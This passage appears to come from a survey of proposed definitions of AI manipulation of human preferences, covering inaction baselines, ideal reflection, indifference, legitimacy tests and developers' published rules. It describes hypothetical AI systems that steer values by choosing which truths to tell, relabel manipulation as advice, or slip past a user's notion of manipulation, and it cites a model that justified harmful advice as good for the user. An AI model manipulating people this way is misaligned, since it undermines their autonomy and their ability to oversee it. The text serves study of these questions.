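### Departing from what would have happened anyway

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler test in a 2024 post called "Formal Faux Corrigibility". The AI compares the person's values with what they would have been if it had done nothing, and is penalized for any difference. Harms says he doesn't know how to formally distinguish good counsel from manipulation, so the penalty covers both. He accepts that this would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy.

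In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that his test concerns terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. Under this test, the AI may still change people's plans for getting those things. It may say that a shop is closed, but it may not tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs that make someone care more about pigs. Harms gave the example of learning on his drive home from work that an accident had closed the road, which led him to take a detour but didn't change his values.

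This reply makes the test more useful. If the patient smoked for pleasure and always wanted a long life, the doctor's warning changes only his plans. The customer, however, now wants something new for its own sake. But people often can't say which of their wants are basic, and someone who hears a true story about pigs may be glad to have heard it. Harms accepts this drawback because he worries about an AI that could warp his values by telling him a series of facts.

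Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. He still doubts he could use the test, because he has no good idea how to give such an abstract motive to the brain-like AI he studies.

Kanwal and Tran would allow a limited amount of influence. Their comparison need not be with doing nothing. For an educational system, it could be with the effect of a human tutor. Let θ_t be the person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The gap between them is

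Δ_t = distance between E[θ_t | π] and E[θ_t | π₀],

and the system must keep within two limits:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ at every step.

The sum counts a lasting change again at every step, so the rule restricts advice that people remember more than advice they forget. Suppose the doctor's warning permanently lowers the patient's wish to smoke by 10 points, each step is a month, and the limit B is 100. The total would exceed the limit in the eleventh month. If the warning's effect wore off after six months, the total would be 60, which is within the limit.

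The formula also compares only averages. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to move a user's politics 10 points to the left or right of the baseline. The average position doesn't change, so the measured gap is zero even though the user is certain to change. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a different problem, which is that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

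### Moving towards what reflection would conclude

A different standard of comparison is Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky would have an AI act on these wishes where they agree.

Byrnes considers a version for one person, based on an idealised copy of that person with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Influence is counsel if it pushes the person towards the copy's conclusions, and manipulation if it pushes them away. This test probably gives the expected answers about the doctor, the drug and the teacher. But the copy has to start reflecting before the customer takes the drug, because a copy that already had the craving might reason its way to approving of it.

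The standard assumes that reflection has a definite result, which may depend on the order in which the copy considers things. One commenter on Byrnes's post imagines experiences that change how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs, where each experience has half the effect of the one before. Suppose there are six experiences, three favouring each animal, and the first moves the person by 1/2. If the three that favour cats come first, the person ends up at

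1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 − 1/64 ≈ 0.77

in favour of cats. If the three that favour dogs come first, the result is 0.77 in favour of dogs. An AI that chose the order could produce either result while showing the person everything.

The same commenter describes a possible remedy, tentatively attributing it to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The AI would consider all of a person's future selves that its available actions could produce, and take an action only if those selves approve of it on the whole. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The selves who saw it would approve, but the many who hadn't could ask an honest AI what that world looks like, and would reject it. The AI therefore wouldn't show the advertisement.

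This resembles the rule by Carroll, Foote and colleagues that gives every reachable version of a person a veto, except that here each version gets something like a vote. Voting permits more than a veto does, but the designers have to decide how to weight the votes. If one experience would make a person love cats and nothing would have the opposite effect, the result depends on how many of the future selves count as having had that experience.

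Byrnes also asks whether an AI that pursued the conclusions idealised versions of people would reach would still let the actual people correct it. They might order it to stop for reasons that their idealised versions would reject.

### Having no stake in what people end up wanting

An AI might be free to inform people as long as it didn't choose the information to make them want anything in particular. In influence diagram terms, it would have no instrumental control incentive over their desires. Path-specific objectives are meant to remove this incentive.

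Byrnes thinks this test fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he hopes advanced AI systems will discover important and surprising truths and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a better way to put things, so it must care what the listener ends up believing. Since people's beliefs affect their desires, the explainer can't be fully indifferent to the listener's desires either, and would fail a strict version of the test.

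A commenter suggests that the AI could care whether people understand the evidence and arguments, but not what they then conclude. The teacher would meet this standard if she wanted the pupil to understand the case for evolution but accepted that the pupil might still reject it. A doctor could likewise make sure that a patient understands the risks without trying to make him quit. This compromise works when understanding and agreement are easy to tell apart, but it is hard to say what it would mean to understand every step of a short mathematical proof and still reject the result.

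Another commenter proposes checking how much the outcome depends on the listener. An AI whose goal is for people to love pink ponies will steer every listener to that conclusion, so an observer can predict the result without knowing anything about the listener, which isn't possible with real advice. This test helps with tastes and careers, but it could mistake the doctor's warning for manipulation, because the warning would persuade most smokers who want to live, whatever else they are like.

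Indifference also permits careless damage. The feed has no stake in whether users care about politics, so it passes.

### Rules that people set for themselves

People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their own preferences should change. On one view, influence is legitimate if it follows the person's meta-preferences. One commenter on Byrnes's post argues that people can consent to what would otherwise be manipulation, as they do in therapy or life coaching. Another replies that a fair number of people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach.

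The customer who buys the drug also consents, and approves afterwards. Consent protects people best when they can foresee the change, and it is hard to foresee what a craving will be like. People also won't have rules about methods of influence that nobody has invented yet. The rules people do have are themselves preferences, so an AI could gain by getting people to relax them first.

Kanwal and Tran use the term differently. Their five meta-preferences are constraints that they chose themselves, not rules collected from each person, and they say that other choices are possible. One of them requires a system not to make people's factual mistakes worse. If b_t is a belief that shapes the person's preferences, the rule is

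E[error in b_{t+1}] ≤ error in b_t.

Another requires the system to protect people's future options more strongly when it is less certain about what they want.

Unlike a limit on the amount of influence, the accuracy rule can allow the doctor's warning while forbidding a lie with the same effect. But a system can steer people by choosing which truths to tell them. For example, an assistant could correct all of a customer's mistakes about one product's faults and none about its rival's. Each correction would make the customer's beliefs more accurate, but together they would favour the rival.

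### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. The second requirement rules out preference lock-in. Otherwise, an AI could satisfy the first requirement by keeping everyone's values as they are.

Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a change in someone's values depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are good. She proposes measuring it by how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender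 keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed.

Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Ammann places Finley's case in between, because Finley didn't set out to change and the recommender may have weakened Finley's ability to stop, though far less than the cult weakened Elsa's. She offers this as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, where the person often can't choose or stop the process. For example, few people would call a six-year-old's schooling manipulation, even though she doesn't direct it.

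Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, suggested a more formal test in the comments on Byrnes's post. It uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In its standard form, a person should now believe a claim A to the same degree x that they expect to believe it later:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

People reasonably don't defer to their later opinions when they expect to be drunk, deceived or forgetful. Demski calls a change legitimate if the person, knowing of it in advance, would defer to their later opinion. A patient who learned that seeing the doctor would convince him of the dangers of smoking would have good reason to be convinced already. Many people know they would enjoy heroin and want more of it, but don't treat this as evidence that heroin is good for them.

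The test explains why the customer's later approval doesn't settle whether the influence was legitimate. But it relies on people knowing in advance which processes to trust, and they may not know whether to trust an unfamiliar AI. Demski says he is mainly defining a convenient term, and he expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

### The criteria applied to the four cases

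The table assumes that the patient smoked for pleasure, that the pupil was already curious about nature, and that the feed's users had cared about politics for its own sake. For the consent rule, it also assumes that each person accepts any influence they knowingly agreed to.

| Influence is acceptable if | Doctor's warning | Addictive drug | Teacher | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wants stay as they would under inaction | No | No | No | No |
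| Terminal values stay as they would under inaction | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| It moves the person towards their ideal conclusions | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| The influencer doesn't care what the person ends up wanting or believing | No | No | No | Yes |
| The person knowingly agreed to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It meets Kanwal and Tran's constraints | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit | Yes, if a human tutor is the baseline | Depends on the limit |
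| It is not both intentional and covert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It does no harm | Yes | Only by the customer's later values | Yes | Depends on the value of following politics |
| The person directs the change and can stop it | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Three of the criteria separate the doctor and the teacher from the seller: preserving terminal values, moving towards ideal conclusions, and letting the person direct the change. Each is hard to apply because designers would have to find out which wants are terminal, what the person would conclude after ideal reflection, or how much control the person really has. The criteria agree with common judgement about these cases, but this is modest evidence for them because writers on manipulation test their criteria on similar cases.

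### Byrnes's argument that no robust definition may exist

Byrnes is looking for a definition of manipulation precise enough to survive a powerful system's attempts to exploit it, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name". He suspects that none exists, because the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will.

His argument starts with psychology. Animals and other people often surprise us, and we treat this unpredictability as a property of the animal or person. If the details of what someone does are hard to predict but the result is not, we say that the person wants the result. For example, nobody can predict the exact movements of someone reaching for a mug of coffee, but we can reliably predict that they will drink it. We then treat this wanting as if it had no earlier cause. We think of ourselves in the same way, as an inner self whose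 wishes begin chains of events.

According to Byrnes, manipulation gets its meaning from this picture. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say he used the person as an instrument. If the person had pressed the button without being lied to, people would trace the action only as far as that person's own will.

People's deepest wishes also have causes, including their upbringing, their surroundings and the hormone that an empty stomach releases. The better an observer can predict someone, the less the observer needs the idea of an uncaused self. Byrnes expects very capable AI to develop concepts that match the world closely, and to see people as systems that respond predictably to interventions. Once such an AI had abandoned the idea of an uncaused self, a motive not to manipulate people that depended on that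 idea might no longer restrain it.

People also tend to describe influence as counsel when they like it and as manipulation when they dislike it. Byrnes observes that people who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill and describe it favourably, citing the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that gradually shifted people's norms towards its own goal, as in his hedonium example, might likewise classify each step as helpful advice.

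Someone who accepts this account of the everyday concept can still hope for a better one. Byrnes accepts that a precise concept could replace it, as physics replaced the intuitive idea of heat with a precise quantity. He argues against this prospect by surveying existing proposals, including the inaction baseline, ideal reflection and indifference, and finding that none meets his needs. The survey can't rule out a proposal that nobody has made yet, and he calls his conclusion his "current guess".

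One commenter defined deceptive manipulation without referring to free will. Under this definition, an AI manipulates a person when it tells them falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give them false beliefs, and they act on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This covers the case of Bob and the button, but not an AI that changes the person's preferences directly, which worries Byrnes most. If an AI brainwashed someone into wanting paperclips, that person could pursue them cleverly, with accurate beliefs and no inner conflict.

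### Whether any general intelligence needs the concept

Wentworth replied to a draft of Byrnes's post by arguing that a precise concept of manipulation must exist. He suggested that general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones and passing them to further instances of the same problem-solver. One instance could often do better at its own task by taking over the others, but if instances did this constantly, the system could never finish anything complicated. So he thinks any working general intelligence must contain some solution that keeps its parts from manipulating one another, and that this solution might also describe how an AI should treat people.

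Byrnes tested this on an example in which someone wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The only quick method is a very hot dryer, which would shrink the sweater. The part of the mind working on drying doesn't solve the problem by deleting the wish to look nice. Byrnes argues that this is because the mind has no such separate parts. A person concentrates on one part of a plan as they might look at one corner of a painting, with the rest still in the background. Because the wish to look nice remains active, the person rejects the hot dryer.

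Wentworth answered that the example wasn't quite right, because deleting the wish wouldn't help to dry the sweater. He said that taking attention away from other goals would help, and that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, and said that people later notice the failure, feel bad about it and learn to avoid it. For AI, he thinks this suggests only the familiar plan of having a system keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from its mistakes.

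Wentworth calls his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it implies that a solution exists without describing it. It also leaves a gap for people who are still working out what they want. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, so a designer can treat interference as manipulation if it makes the whole mind do worse at that goal. An undecided person has no fixed goal to judge interference against, so a rule that protects subgoals from one another might offer no guidance on how to help someone choose their goals.

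Jacob Cannell has argued for building AI that maximises human empowerment. Byrnes read him as saying that an AI would learn what it means for itself not to be manipulated, then apply this to people. Byrnes doubted this would work, because an AI that wants paperclips resists manipulation only to protect a goal it already has, while people are still discovering their goals.

Cannell answered that this wasn't quite his view. He expects powerful AI to develop a notion of its own empowerment, but he says that this alone would produce a dangerous AI with no concern for others. He also agreed that an AI could manipulate people while empowering them, since manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. But he thinks any approach to alignment, not just empowerment, will face this trade-off, as parents do with children.

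### Asking people to judge the unclear cases

Another commenter thinks a perfect definition of manipulation is unnecessary. People could instruct an AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases for them to decide. If the AI said it liked pink ponies and planned to keep presenting futures that emphasised them, its user could tell it to stop.

A critic of this proposal replied that an AI with its own stake in the outcome would look for ways to change the user's mind that don't match the user's idea of manipulation. The user might never object, even though a description of the whole process beforehand would have alarmed them. The commenter who made the proposal thinks the AI would put the user's wishes first if it cared more about following instructions than about ponies. The critic remained pessimistic, expecting that AI built with current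 methods would probably also want positive feedback. The proposal therefore works best when an AI has little to gain from influencing people, which the designs that remove incentives try to ensure.

### How developers put the rule into words

AI companies can't wait for a formal definition of manipulation, so they write their rules in ordinary language. In its *Model Spec* (2025), its published framework for how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This promise concerns what people do with the models, and it emphasises purpose and scale. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also instructs the model not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counts leaving out viewpoints as one possible way of doing so.

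The rule against an agenda is close to the indifference criterion combined with intent. It would forbid dropping political news from a feed to make users less political, but perhaps not dropping it because users scrolled past it. OpenAI also promises users of its consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which favours giving the doctor's warning even though it may change what the user wants.

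In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic judges influence more by its method. It instructs Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also adds a test for covertness, which is that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The seller could pass this disclosure test, but a craving plausibly bypasses rational agency, so the two rules together cover more cases than either would alone.

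Neither company formally defines its terms, so the model has to interpret words such as "agenda" and "rational agency" in each conversation. Byrnes limits his argument to brain-like AI, not language models. But the small model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, which is the kind of favourable interpretation Byrnes expects from more capable systems.
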